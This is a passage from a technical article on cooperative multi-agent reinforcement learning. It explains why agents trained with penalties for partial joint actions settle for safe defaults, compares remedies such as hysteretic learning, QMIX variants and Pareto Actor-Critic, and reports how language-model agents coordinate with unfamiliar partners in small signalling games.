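*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a more flexible mixture, which a neural network learns and can adjust to the situation. The only restriction is that the mixture must be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Under either rule, the team's estimated value is highest when every agent picks its own highest-valued action, so the agents don't have to search 1.7 million combinations or communicate.

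The restriction rules out payoffs like those in the beam example, where lifting is good only if the other robot lifts too. If robot A values lifting above waiting, a monotonic rule requires the team's value to be at least as high when A lifts as when A waits, whatever B does. That is right if B lifts (10 against −10) but wrong if B waits (−10 against 2). If A values waiting above lifting, the rule gives the wrong order when B lifts. If A values them equally, the team's value must be the same for both, which is wrong whatever B does. No set of values for A can therefore represent these payoffs correctly. The same argument applies to any task in which S > D > F and one agent's failure to act turns success into partial execution, because each agent's better action then depends on what the others do at that moment.

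A method that cannot represent the payoffs may still choose correctly. If all four combinations count equally and each method minimizes its squared error, the closest fits to the beam example are:

| | True payoff | VDN's estimate | QMIX's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| One lifts | −10 | −2 | −6 |
| Both wait | 2 | −6 | −6 |

Both methods would choose to lift. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of QMIX, contains a similar two-by-two example that QMIX solves even though it cannot represent it.

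An underestimate like VDN's for lifting can do harm in other games, though. The same paper describes a game in which one agent first chooses between a sure 7 for the team and a second game that gives the team 8 if both agents then pick the right action. VDN learned which actions to pick in the second game but valued them at 6.51 instead of 8, so the agent chose the 7. QMIX valued them correctly and got 8. VDN's error made its agents needlessly cautious, since they would have coordinated correctly in the second game.

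QMIX also fails when there are more actions. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a three-by-three table, which is the beam example with 2 subtracted from every payoff and a second way of not lifting. The payoffs are 8 if both robots lift, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. In the fit the paper presents, both lifting has a value of −12, so the robots choose not to lift. This table is a borderline case, because a monotonic fit with 8 for both lifting and −6 for everything else has a smaller total squared error (288 against 400). With a third way of not lifting, however, the best fit does lead the robots not to lift, since it gives about −9 to every combination in which anyone lifts and 0 to the rest. Rashid and colleagues point out that failures of this type would persist even if the algorithm had the true value of every joint action, so more exploration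 or computing power would not fix them.

Larger teams make the imbalance worse. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) tests a six-agent version of the climbing game. The team gets 6 if all six agents choose the ambitious action, 0 if only some do, and 3 if none do. With random partners, an agent averages about 0.02 from the ambitious action and about 0.40 from a safe one. Independent learners and VDN both settled for 3. The best of the 729 joint actions should have come up about 137 times in the 100,000 random samples, so the methods did not fail for lack of examples. Both also settled for 3 out of a possible 6 in a six-agent penalty game.

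### Eight hunters and eight prey

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) introduced a larger test that has become a standard illustration of the problem. Eight hunters chase eight prey on a ten-by-ten grid, and each hunter sees only the five-by-five area around it. A hunter can move in four directions, stay still, or try to catch a prey next to it. If two neighbouring hunters try at once, the team scores 10, and the prey and both hunters leave the grid. Each capture therefore removes two hunters, which limits a team to four captures and a score of 40. If a hunter tries alone, the team receives a punishment p. An episode ends when every hunter has left or after 200 steps.

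Böhmer and colleagues varied the punishment and trained each method several times from different random starting points:

| Punishment for a lone attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | VDN does as well as a method that values pairs of actions |
| Between 0 and −1.5 | VDN becomes less reliable as the punishment grows |
| −1.5 | VDN fails completely |
| −2 | Independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX all score 0 |

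These punishments are mild. At −2, one capture offsets five failed attempts, so a pair should try whenever its chance of success is better than one in six. The hunters gave up because they made most of their early attempts alone. When hunters explore at random, two of them are rarely beside the same prey and trying to catch it on the same turn.

A steady score of 0 means that the hunters had learned not to try to catch prey, because trying is the only action in this game that can gain or lose points. Hunters that kept trying and failing would score below zero, since every lone attempt loses 2 points. The hunters therefore received D, the payoff of the safe default, in a task where S was available.

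Böhmer and colleagues also saw how hard it is to recover once agents give up on the joint action. They tested versions of their method in which only some pairs of hunters had a shared value for their combined actions. Some runs came close to the best possible score and others scored 0. They suggest that in the failed runs, pairs without a shared value made the lucky early captures, and the hunters had stopped trying by the time another pair might have learned from a capture.

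The experiments date from 2019 and show the limits of the methods common at the time. Later methods solve this task, as does the fully connected version of the coordination graphs in the same paper. The results still matter for interpreting benchmark scores. QMIX was then the leading method on a popular set of simulated StarCraft battles, but Böhmer and colleagues concluded that those battles probably do not involve relative overgeneralization. A high score on them is therefore no evidence that a method can learn a joint action that is penalized when only some agents do their part.

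Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* that this failure affects policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly, as well as Q-learning. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats it as an open problem, in which caution about unpredictable partners keeps a team from its best joint solution.

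### Inaction in training, damage in use

Agents penalized for partial execution early in training usually stop attempting the joint action and don't resume, so the trained team rarely or never incurs those penalties. If a deployed team does attempt the lift, partial execution can cause real damage. A lost message, a seized motor or an unfamiliar partner may cause the team to drop the beam before any agent can learn from the failure.

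A low count of penalties at the end of training is therefore ambiguous. Matignon and colleagues also tested two simulated predators that got 10 for a joint capture and −50 for colliding or going in alone. Of the four learning methods they compared, ordinary Q-learning received the fewest penalties, 2,325 over the last 1,000 trials against 3,333 to 6,109 for the others. It also made the fewest captures, so anyone judging by penalties alone would have picked the worst team. An evaluation has to report the number of attempts along with the number of failures, and the team's score along with D.

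A designer could get the hunters to act by leaving the penalty out of the simulator, since VDN learned the task well when lone attempts weren't penalized. But the hunters would then have no reason to learn to check for a partner before attempting a catch, and the penalty for every lone attempt would still apply outside the simulator.

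## Training methods that recover the joint action

A designer who keeps the penalty in the simulator can change how agents learn from failed attempts, what their value estimates can represent, or which combinations of actions they try.

The simplest remedy is longer exploration. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for QMIX on the eight-hunter task. With a punishment of −2 for a lone attempt, the hunters failed to learn to capture prey when the share of random actions fell to its minimum within 50,000 steps, but they learned when the decline took a million steps. With a punishment of −5, they failed even on the longer schedule, although a pair should still try whenever its chance of success is better than one in three.

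### Giving failures less weight

Unlike ordinary Q-learning, distributed Q-learning never lowers an estimate. An agent raises its estimate for an action only when a result exceeds it, so the estimate ends up equal to the best result the action has produced. In the beam example, the final estimates are 10 for lifting and 2 for waiting, no matter how often the partner failed to lift.

This optimism would not be enough in the penalty game, where two different pairs of actions both give a reward of 10 and mixing actions from the two pairs brings a penalty. Distributed Q-learning therefore adds the rule that an agent changes its preferred action only when its best value improves. Both agents receive their first 10 in the same round, so both settle on the actions they took in that round. If each combination of actions always has the same result, this method provably finds the best joint action.

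Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It has one learning rate for good news and a smaller one for bad news:

If r ≥ Q: Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If r < Q: Q ← Q + β(r − Q), with β smaller than α

With α = 0.1, one lone lift cut an ordinary learner's estimate from 4 to 2.6. With β = 0.01, a hysteretic learner's estimate drops only to 3.86. If the next lift succeeds, the estimate rises to about 4.47, so one success more than makes up for one failure.

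Over many attempts, the estimate settles near the value at which upward and downward steps balance. If lifting succeeds with probability p, that value is

Q = (αpS + β(1 − p)F) / (αp + β(1 − p))

When sweeping is added to the beam task, a partner acting at random lifts a third of the time, and an ordinary learner stops lifting. A hysteretic learner with these rates values lifting at about 6.7 and not lifting at about 1.4, so it keeps lifting until its partner learns to lift too.

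Lenient learning gives each action a temperature that falls every time the agent chooses it. While the temperature is high, the agent ignores most results below its current estimate of the action's value, on the assumption that its partners are still exploring. As the temperature falls, the agent learns from more of these results, and eventually from all of them.

Matignon and colleagues compared several of these methods. They left out lenient learning because its settings were too hard to tune, but included two other alternatives to ordinary Q-learning. WoLF-PHC changes an agent's behaviour slowly when the agent is doing better than its own past average and quickly when it is doing worse. Recursive FMQ tracks how often an action brings its best known reward, and uses that frequency f to score the action:

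Score = f × (best reward) + (1 − f) × (average reward)

The table shows how often each method found the best joint action. In the partly random climbing game, the 7 is the average of a random reward. In the last column, the safe reward of 7 in Boutilier's game becomes 14 or 0 with equal probability.

| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, partly random | Boutilier's game, k = −100 | Boutilier's game, k = −100, random safe reward |
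|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | 6% | 12% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 39% |
| WoLF-PHC | 0% | 0% | not tested | 8% | 14% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |

In games without randomness, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning succeed where ordinary learners fail. With randomness, distributed Q-learning fails and hysteretic Q-learning performs worse. Recursive FMQ performs best in random games, but it works only in games with a single decision. Even in one of these, the climbing game, it succeeded in just 58% of trials when every reward was random.

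More agents make noise harder to handle. In a five-agent penalty game, hysteretic learners found the best outcome in 91% of trials when rewards were fixed and 56% when they were partly random. Ordinary Q-learning dropped from 100% to 10%, and recursive FMQ from 97% to 94%. Each trial took 80,000 rounds, although each agent makes only one choice among three actions per round. Ordinary Q-learning's 100% depended on a hand-tuned exploration schedule, which hysteretic learners also needed.

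### Representing the value of the joint action

All the learners above keep values only for their own actions. If a designer can train the team in a simulator that records every agent's actions, the team can learn from the joint action instead.

Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's monotonic mixture but gives some errors more weight than others when fitting it. A separate network without the monotonic restriction estimates the value of each joint action. Training gives full weight to the joint action the agents currently prefer and to any with a higher estimated value. Every other combination gets a smaller weight, such as 0.1, so failed attempts lower the estimate for a successful one by less. The agents still act separately after training.

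Coordination graphs, which solved the eight-hunter task for Böhmer and colleagues, add a value for each pair of agents:

Q_team = sum of Qᵢ for each agent + sum of Qᵢⱼ for each connected pair

With two robots, the pair term can represent the beam table exactly. For eight agents with six actions each, connecting every pair takes 28 tables of 36 entries, or 1,008 values, instead of the 1.7 million in a full joint table. But no agent can find its part of the best combination from its own values alone. The agents have to pass messages along the graph before they act, or a central computer has to choose for them.

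Pairwise values also cannot represent every payoff table. Suppose three robots must lift together, with the payoffs of the beam example. No sum of individual and pair values matches that table exactly, because the value of two robots lifting depends on whether the third lifts too. The closest fit is off by only 1 in each of the eight combinations and still ranks the full lift first. The error can matter more with larger action sets, as a three-agent climbing game shows below.

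Tao and colleagues offer an explanation for why methods such as Weighted QMIX still get stuck. They call a joint action a stable point if the agents still prefer it after the method refits its values with that action as the current choice. Training can settle on any stable point, good or bad.

Suppose two hunters currently prefer not to attack and rarely explore. Nearly all their joint actions yield a reward of 0, and occasionally one hunter attacks alone, for a reward of −2. A monotonic mixture can fit both outcomes by assigning −2 to every combination in which anyone attacks. This value is wrong only for the joint catch, which almost never happens. After refitting, the hunters still prefer not to attack, so inaction is a stable point.

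Tao and colleagues found a different weakness in each of three methods meant to improve on QMIX. For Weighted QMIX, they constructed a payoff table in which the best joint action is not a stable point at any weight. QPLEX can have several inferior stable points. In ResQ, the best joint action is the only stable point, but an equally good fit can rank another action first, so the agents may find the best joint action and then stop choosing it.

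Their own method, multi-round value factorisation, makes inferior choices unstable one after another. In the beam task with sweeping added, it would work like this:

1. The agents fit the original payoffs and choose not to lift, which pays 2.
2. The method subtracts 2 from every payoff and raises anything negative to zero. Both lifting is now worth 8, and every other combination is worth 0.
3. A monotonic mixture can represent these new values exactly, so the agents choose to lift.
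4. The method subtracts 10 from the original payoffs. Nothing remains above zero, so the agents stop and keep the lift.

The clipping works because a failed lift no longer looks worse than waiting once the team is searching only for improvements on waiting. In theory, with exact joint values, an ideal mixture and little enough exploration, each round improves on the last until the best joint action is found. In practice, Tao and colleagues used three rounds and tested the method on the eight-hunter task:

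| Punishment for a lone attempt | Older factorisation methods | Multi-round factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All do well | Does well |
| −2 | QMIX fails, Weighted QMIX does adequately, ResQ fluctuates | Best result |
| −5 | Hunters avoid attacking and score about 0 | Best result |

The share of decisions that came from the second round rose from 30% with no punishment to nearly 50% with the largest punishment. Only about 5% came from the third round.

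The method often misses the best joint action when good ones are very rare. This happened in a game with five agents and eight actions each, where only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions had positive rewards, though the method still did better than the alternatives. Three rounds also take roughly three times as much computation as QMIX.

For robots in the field, the communication requirement may matter more. Each agent needs to know what the whole team chose in the previous round, and the stopping rule uses an estimate based on every agent's observations. If a message is lost between rounds, the result could be partial execution, with one robot acting on the first plan and its partner on the second.

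### Assuming that partners will do their part

A designer can also have each agent judge its actions by what would happen if its partners responded well. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) builds this assumption into a policy-gradient method. During training, a shared network called a critic estimates the value of every joint action. When an agent updates its policy, it scores its own action by the critic's highest estimate across all possible partner actions.

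In the beam example, the update uses a value of 10 for lifting and 2 for waiting, no matter what the partner is currently doing. This assumes the partner will choose the best matching action, which is reasonable for a team with a shared reward because the partner also gains most from the best joint action. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and no longer needs the critic.

Christianos and colleagues tested Pareto Actor-Critic on Boulder Push, in which two agents must push a boulder to the edge of an eight-by-eight grid. The agents get 0.1 when they push together, −0.1 when one pushes alone, and 1 for finishing, and the best possible policy averages 1.35. Pareto Actor-Critic had the highest returns of the methods tested, but its returns were negative for the first half of training because its agents kept trying to push together despite the penalties. VDN and QMIX also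 learned the task, but their agents sometimes still pushed alone.

The penalty was larger in a foraging game, where agents got 1 for collecting food together and −0.6 for a failed attempt, so a team should try whenever its chance of success is above 0.375. With two agents, only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant of it scored well above zero. With three agents, Pareto Actor-Critic came close to the maximum of 1. The variant, whose critic is a coordination graph, reached about 0.6, as did MAPPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Christianos and colleagues interpret 0.6 as a sign that these agents could not collect food that needed all three of them. The variant also settled for an inferior outcome in a three-agent climbing game, again apparently because its critic uses pairwise values.

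The main drawback is that the critic has to consider every combination of partner actions. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions at every step. The coordination-graph variant avoids that search and ran on StarCraft battles with seven and nine agents, but those battles do not test whether it would recover a risky joint action in a large team.

An agent that assumes its partners will act well still does not know which good plan they will follow. Friends Q-learning, an older method that makes the same assumption, repeatedly failed in the penalty game because one agent chose one 10-point plan and its partner chose the other, which gave a reward of −100. Pareto Actor-Critic avoided this because each agent learns a policy as well as values, and the policies moved towards the same plan during training.

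Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use optimism only to choose which actions to try. They point out that a joint action's influence on training depends on how often the agents sample it. If successful captures are rare in the data, the fitted values will mostly reflect failures.

Each agent therefore has two networks. One learns values in the usual way and makes the final decisions. The other learns an optimistic value for each action, which is the highest return the action seems able to reach, by giving very little weight to results below its current estimate. The agent still explores with probability ε, but it picks actions with high optimistic values more often instead of choosing uniformly at random. Both hunters are then more likely to attack at the same moment, which gives the decision-making network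 more successful captures to learn from.

Adding this form of exploration to VDN and QMIX produced the highest scores and the fastest learning on the hunting task, at punishments of both −2 and −4. Without it, QMIX scored 0 at both punishments, and VDN learned only at −2. QMIX still failed at −4 with noise added to its value estimates or a reward for curiosity, so more exploration was not enough unless it was directed towards good joint actions.

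Zhang and colleagues found that Weighted QMIX also learned the task, though more slowly, whereas Tao and colleagues found that it succeeded only when punishments were moderate. Exploration schedules may explain part of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues reduced random exploration over 200,000 steps, four times as long as Tao and colleagues did. Rankings of methods based on scores from different papers may therefore be unreliable.

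### When the danger is real

Optimistic learning assumes that bad outcomes come from partners who are still learning. If those outcomes come from slippery floors, faulty motors or a partner who will never be reliable, an optimistic agent may underestimate a danger that remains after training.

For a hysteretic learner, the size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose both robots always lift, but the beam slips by chance in two lifts out of three. The true average is −3.33, so they should leave it alone. With the learning rates used above, a hysteretic learner still values lifting at about 6.7. It will prefer lifting to a certain 2 whenever

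p / (1 − p) > (β/α) × (D − F) / (S − D)

An ordinary learner has β/α = 1 and follows the usual break-even rule. With β/α at 0.1, the learner requires only a tenth of the odds that rule demands. In the beam example, its break-even probability falls from 0.6 to 0.13, and with F = −100 it falls from 0.927 to 0.56. If nobody changes a ratio chosen to get the robots through early training, they will keep accepting a higher risk of accidents afterward.

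In one experiment by Matignon and colleagues, this kind of optimism appears to have left a team worse off than doing nothing. The two-predator task had a reward of 10 and a penalty of −50, and moves sometimes went wrong by chance. By the end of training, predators using distributed Q-learning made about 25 captures per trial but received about six penalties. If each recorded penalty subtracted 50 from the team's reward once, they gained about 250 per trial and lost about 305, so they would have done better standing still. Hysteretic predators made about 40 captures and received about three penalties, for a net gain of roughly 230.

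Optimism can also make a team too cautious, because an optimistic learner favours the option with the best possible outcome, which may be the safe one. In the random version of Boutilier's game, staying out gives a reward of 14 or 0, for an average of 7. A distributed Q-learner values staying out at 14, which is more than it expects from coordinating. All 200 trained pairs stayed out, even in a version with no penalty for miscoordination.

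*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* provides a way to separate hope about partners from hope about chance. It replaces the average payoff with a formula that gives extra weight to good outcomes:

V = (1/λ) ln E[exp(λ × payoff)]

E is the average, and λ sets how optimistic V is. When λ is close to zero, V is close to the ordinary average, and as λ grows, V approaches the best possible outcome. With a partner that lifts a third of the time and λ = 0.1, lifting is worth about 1.4 and not lifting about −0.7, so an agent keeps trying to lift. An agent using ordinary averages would stop, because lifting averages −3.33 and not lifting −2.

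In the paper's definition, this optimism applies only to the agents' choices. The value function still averages over chance events, so lifting a beam that slips two times in three would keep its value of −3.33. But the practical learning rule relies on each joint action always leading to the same next situation. A learner that applied it to the slipping beam would treat chance like a partner's choice. At λ = 0.2, it would value lifting at about 4.7 and prefer it to a guaranteed 2.

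Lenient learners deal with the problem by becoming less forgiving over time. Once their leniency has faded, their estimate of a lift that fails by chance two times in three falls back towards its true value, and the robots stop attempting it. If the earlier failures came from a partner who has since learned to lift, the estimate stays high. But if leniency fades before the partner has learned, the robots give up as ordinary learners do, and if it lasts too long, they keep attempting a lift that is not worth the risk.

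Methods that learn a value for each joint action can better tell the two causes apart. Their estimate for "both lift" includes the times when both robots lifted and the beam slipped, but not the times when only one lifted. If these estimates are accurate, Pareto Actor-Critic and multi-round factorisation can be optimistic about partners while still counting chance accidents. But when Christianos and colleagues trained their critic using only one step of real rewards at a time, it greatly overestimated returns and the agents did worse. Using five steps largely fixed this.

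None of these methods protects an agent from a partner that remains unreliable. An agent trained to assume that its partner will lift has little reason to check, whereas strategic risk aversion trains agents to allow for partners that deviate. Zhang and colleagues' optimistic exploration carries less of this risk than the other methods because its decision-making network learns from ordinary returns. That network still learns mostly alongside partners that have become reliable, so failures that are rare in training will have little effect on it.

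### Agents that predict each other's learning

Some training methods have each agent predict how the others are about to change, then respond to that prediction. This can help when agents have conflicting goals, but in a cooperative task with a large penalty it can keep the agents mismatched.

Suppose each robot gradually adjusts its probability of lifting. If B lifts with probability q, the team's benefit from A lifting more often is proportional to 32q − 12, which is positive when q is above 0.375, the usual threshold for joining. The same rule applies to B.

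Now suppose A always lifts and B always waits. Without anticipation, B moves towards lifting at a rate of 20, while A moves towards waiting at a rate of 12. B changes faster, so they end up lifting together.

With anticipation, each robot first predicts its partner's next step by multiplying the partner's rate of change by a look-ahead setting η. If η = 0.06, A predicts that B is about to start lifting, so A keeps lifting. B predicts that A's probability of lifting will fall from 1 to 0.28, which is below 0.375, so B keeps waiting. Because each robot expects the other to change, neither does, and the beam falls every time.

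In this model, the mismatch is stable when

η > (S − F) / [(D − F)(S + D − 2F)]

The threshold is about 0.052 for F = −10 and 0.005 for F = −100. A setting of 0.02 would therefore be harmless at F = −10, but would make the mismatch stable once F fell below about −26. Two copies of the same algorithm can work well in a simulator with a mild penalty, then get stuck in the mismatch when a designer raises the penalty to a more realistic level.

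Ranking the agents removes the problem in the two-robot case because at least one robot corrects the mismatch. If only A looks ahead, B responds to A's actual behaviour and starts lifting. If only B looks ahead, A sees that B is waiting and stops lifting, so the team returns to the safe default.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether chance affects the outcome, how many agents must act together, and whether they can communicate when they act.

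| Task | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each combination always has the same result, and agents see only their own actions | Distributed Q-learning | Unreliable once chance affects rewards |
| Some chance, and agents see only their own actions | Hysteretic or lenient learning | Needs careful tuning and can understate real danger |
| A few agents, with a simulator that records every action | Pareto Actor-Critic | The number of combinations grows exponentially |
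| Many agents that depend on each other in pairs and can exchange messages | Coordination graph | Can miss joint actions that need three or more agents |
| Many agents that must act without communicating | VDN or QMIX with optimistic exploration | Little evidence where rewards are random |
| A severe penalty, with reliable communication | Multi-round factorisation | More computation and dependence on messages |

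Slower exploration is worth trying before any of these, since it requires no new algorithm. If the agents still score D, the designer can work down the table to the row that fits. Weighted QMIX is a reasonable fallback for agents that cannot communicate, since it has worked at moderate penalties in more than one set of experiments.

The evidence for these methods is strongest in small games and simulated grids with fixed rewards. It is much weaker when a severe penalty, random outcomes and many agents occur together, and Matignon and colleagues found that no method they tested handled all the difficulties at once. After training with any form of optimism, a designer should therefore freeze the agents' policies and estimate the success rate by counting successes and partial executions. The agents' own value estimates are a poor guide because optimistic training may inflate them by design.

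## Preparing agents for partners they have not trained with

An agent can score perfectly with the partners it trained with and fail with others. Suppose two firms each train a pair of beam-lifting robots. Once the beam is off the ground, the robots can carry it left or right, as long as both choose the same direction. One firm's pair learns to go left, the other's learns to go right, and both pairs score 10 in every test. If a customer then puts one robot from each firm on the same beam, they lift it together, then pull in opposite directions and drop it.

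Researchers call testing agents with their own training partners self-play, and testing them with independently made partners cross-play. Training only in self-play gives an agent no reason to prefer the direction an unfamiliar partner would choose. If each pair settles on left or right by chance, agents from different pairs match half the time and average 0, less than the 2 for leaving the beam alone. With ten equally good plans, they would match one time in ten and average −8.

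*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating conventions as self-sustaining. The carrying direction persists because a robot that switches direction alone drops the beam. More practice with the same partner therefore entrenches the choice, however arbitrary it was.

Agents can perform much worse with partners they have not trained with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) lists earlier results from Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where two agents prepare and deliver food. In one layout, agents trained in ordinary self-play scored an average of 154 with their training partners and −55 with partners from other runs of the same algorithm. In another layout, the averages were 145 and −81. A pair that never moved would presumably have scored about 0.

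### What a signal is worth to a stranger

The Cat and Dog game described earlier shows how sure an agent must be that a stranger shares its code. Call the player who sees the animal Alice and the guesser Bob. If Bob reads the light as Alice meant it with probability c, signalling averages 10c − 10(1 − c). Removing the wall guarantees 5, so signalling is better only when

c > 0.75

Two strangers with no reason to favour either code have c = 0.5, and a signal between them averages 0.

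Each player can also opt out, Alice by ending the game for 1 point and Bob by declining to guess for 0.5. Once Alice has signalled, the guaranteed 5 is no longer available, and Bob should guess if he thinks the probability that he has the code right is above 0.525. If the true probability is 0.6, Bob is right to guess, but Alice should not have signalled. Similarly, a beam robot may be right to join an attempt that its partner should not have started.

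Strangers can rely on a code only if a large majority of agents use it. If 80% of agents take "on" to mean cat, Alice averages 6 by signalling with that code. But two agents drawn at random, each using its own code, match only 68% of the time and average 3.6. Random pairs average more than the guaranteed 5 only when more than about 85% of agents share a code.

### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on nine games, each built around one coordination problem. They used two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules and its own observations and chooses one action at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that can play both roles. In the prompts, the researchers explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for high cross-play scores.

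GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote programs. Text agents cost more to run, so only GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast played all nine games that way, each with a copy of itself.

An average score can hide serious failures. A pair that scores 10 in four games out of five and 0 in the fifth averages 8, the same as a pair that always scores 8. Hayler and colleagues therefore also report a coordination failure rate, the share of games that end at or below a threshold score. The threshold is 0 in Cat and Dog, −20 in Brittle Bridge and 49.5 in the ten-round games, where the safe option earns 50.

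| Game | What the players must do | GPT-5.2 with its copy | Grok 4.1 Fast with its copy | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal the animal or pay to reveal it | 9% | 53% | 51% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Do the same for ten rounds, with time to form a code | 16% | 4% | 39% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | Form a code without knowing which button shows which signal | 14% | 8% | 28% |
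| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a hidden card, with one best code | 10% | 23% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a hidden card, with two equally good codes | 20% | 21% | 3% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge one at a time | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits | 2% | 0% | 17% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that meet at a good cell | 22% | 34% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers | Pick the same lever without shared numbering | 2% | 2% | 12% |

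In Cat and Dog, copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 and copies of Grok averaged −0.75, both below the guaranteed 5. The programs that the models wrote averaged 9.75 when each program played both roles, but −0.51 when paired with a program written by a different model, about the same as choosing by coin flip.

Researchers usually measure cross-play by running one implementation several times from different random starting points and pairing the results, because having several groups build the same method takes a lot of resources. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found no meaningful gap between this shortcut and pairing agents from separate implementations. For language models, the shortcut can mislead. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.5 with programs from other GPT-5.2 runs and −3.0 with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored about 9 when each played both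 roles, but programs from separate runs averaged −7.5 together because they often used opposite codes. A designer therefore needs partners from other developers as well as from other runs.

### Codes that seem natural

The agents' written reasoning shows how they came to rely on a signal. In the failed game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that neither code had an inherent advantage and that removing the wall was safe, but then reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, wrote that "on" would naturally mean dog because a light works as a warning, and did not mention the option of declining to guess.

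The programs had similar trouble with alphabetical order. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

If each model consistently treated the same choices as natural, it could at least coordinate with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling text agents that their partner was an identical copy. Without this information, GPT-5.2 playing Alice removed the wall in about 75% of trials. With it, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% and otherwise switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal.

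Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when they saw only a signal. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always switched on the light. More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to imagine a shared code. Newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but by very different amounts:

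| Share of trials in which Alice removed the wall | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

### Training away arbitrary codes

Two training methods from before the language-model work address the same problem. Other-play discourages codes that depend on interchangeable labels. The designer first lists the task's symmetries, which are label changes that leave the payoffs the same, such as swapping "light on" and "light off". During training, the simulator randomly swaps those labels for one player. If Alice uses "on" to mean cat, Bob therefore reads it as dog half the time. Her average payoff from signalling is 0, so she learns to remove the wall instead.

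Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. At the first level, the agent treats each action as if the partner had chosen it at random, so it learns only what the action directly reveals. Bob learns nothing about the animal from a lit bulb, so he takes 0.5 instead of guessing. Alice learns to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal for himself. At later levels, agents build on this common starting point and can infer more from each other's actions.

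Both methods lead agents to the guaranteed 5 in Cat and Dog, but they are harder to use in larger tasks. Other-play requires a designer who knows the task's symmetries, and off-belief learning requires a lot of computation and a simulator that can play out imagined histories. Across six Overcooked V2 layouts, other-play agents' average scores ranged from 121 to 175 with partners from the same training run (self-play), but from −11 to 62 with partners from other runs (cross-play). In the card game Yokai, off-belief learning scored 4.5 in self-play and 2.8 in cross-play, while other-play scored 6.6 and 4.8.

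Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue in *ConventionPlay* that people do not always settle on the symmetrical solution that other-play looks for, even when one exists, and often keep habits from earlier partners. An agent that refuses to follow any arbitrary convention will coordinate badly with people who already share one, such as driving on the left.

### A shared written rule

Developers who cannot train their agents together can still agree on a paragraph to put in every agent's prompt. Hayler and colleagues call this paragraph a coordination-friendly definition. Their hand-written instruction is to avoid arbitrary conventions by checking whether an equivalent signal could replace the one chosen and whether two similar players could swap roles.

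The rule reduced text agents' failure rates in six of the nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. Its effect on average scores depended heavily on the game:

| Game and agents | Without the rule | With the rule | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog, Grok text agents | −0.75 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Cat and Dog, programs by different models | −0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok text agents | 95.8 | 50.0 | 50 |
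| Ad-Hoc Conventions, GPT-5.2 text agents | 82.7 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, programs by different models | 25.5 | 36.2 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs by different models | 9.5 | 7.1 | 8 |

Worked examples were less effective than the rule. In a later Cat and Dog test with 16 pairings of text agents, the average score was 3.3 without help and 4.3 when the prompts included examples of good coordination from three other games. With the rule, every pairing scored exactly 5. Each pairing played only five games, so the difference between 3.3 and 4.3 may be due to chance.

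Hayler and colleagues also had language models propose and test rules, using Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning rule, about a third as long as the hand-written one, was for agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and avoid those that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. It did better overall than the hand-written rule for Grok's text agents, and it brought modest gains when programs written by different models played together.

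### Strategic risk aversion

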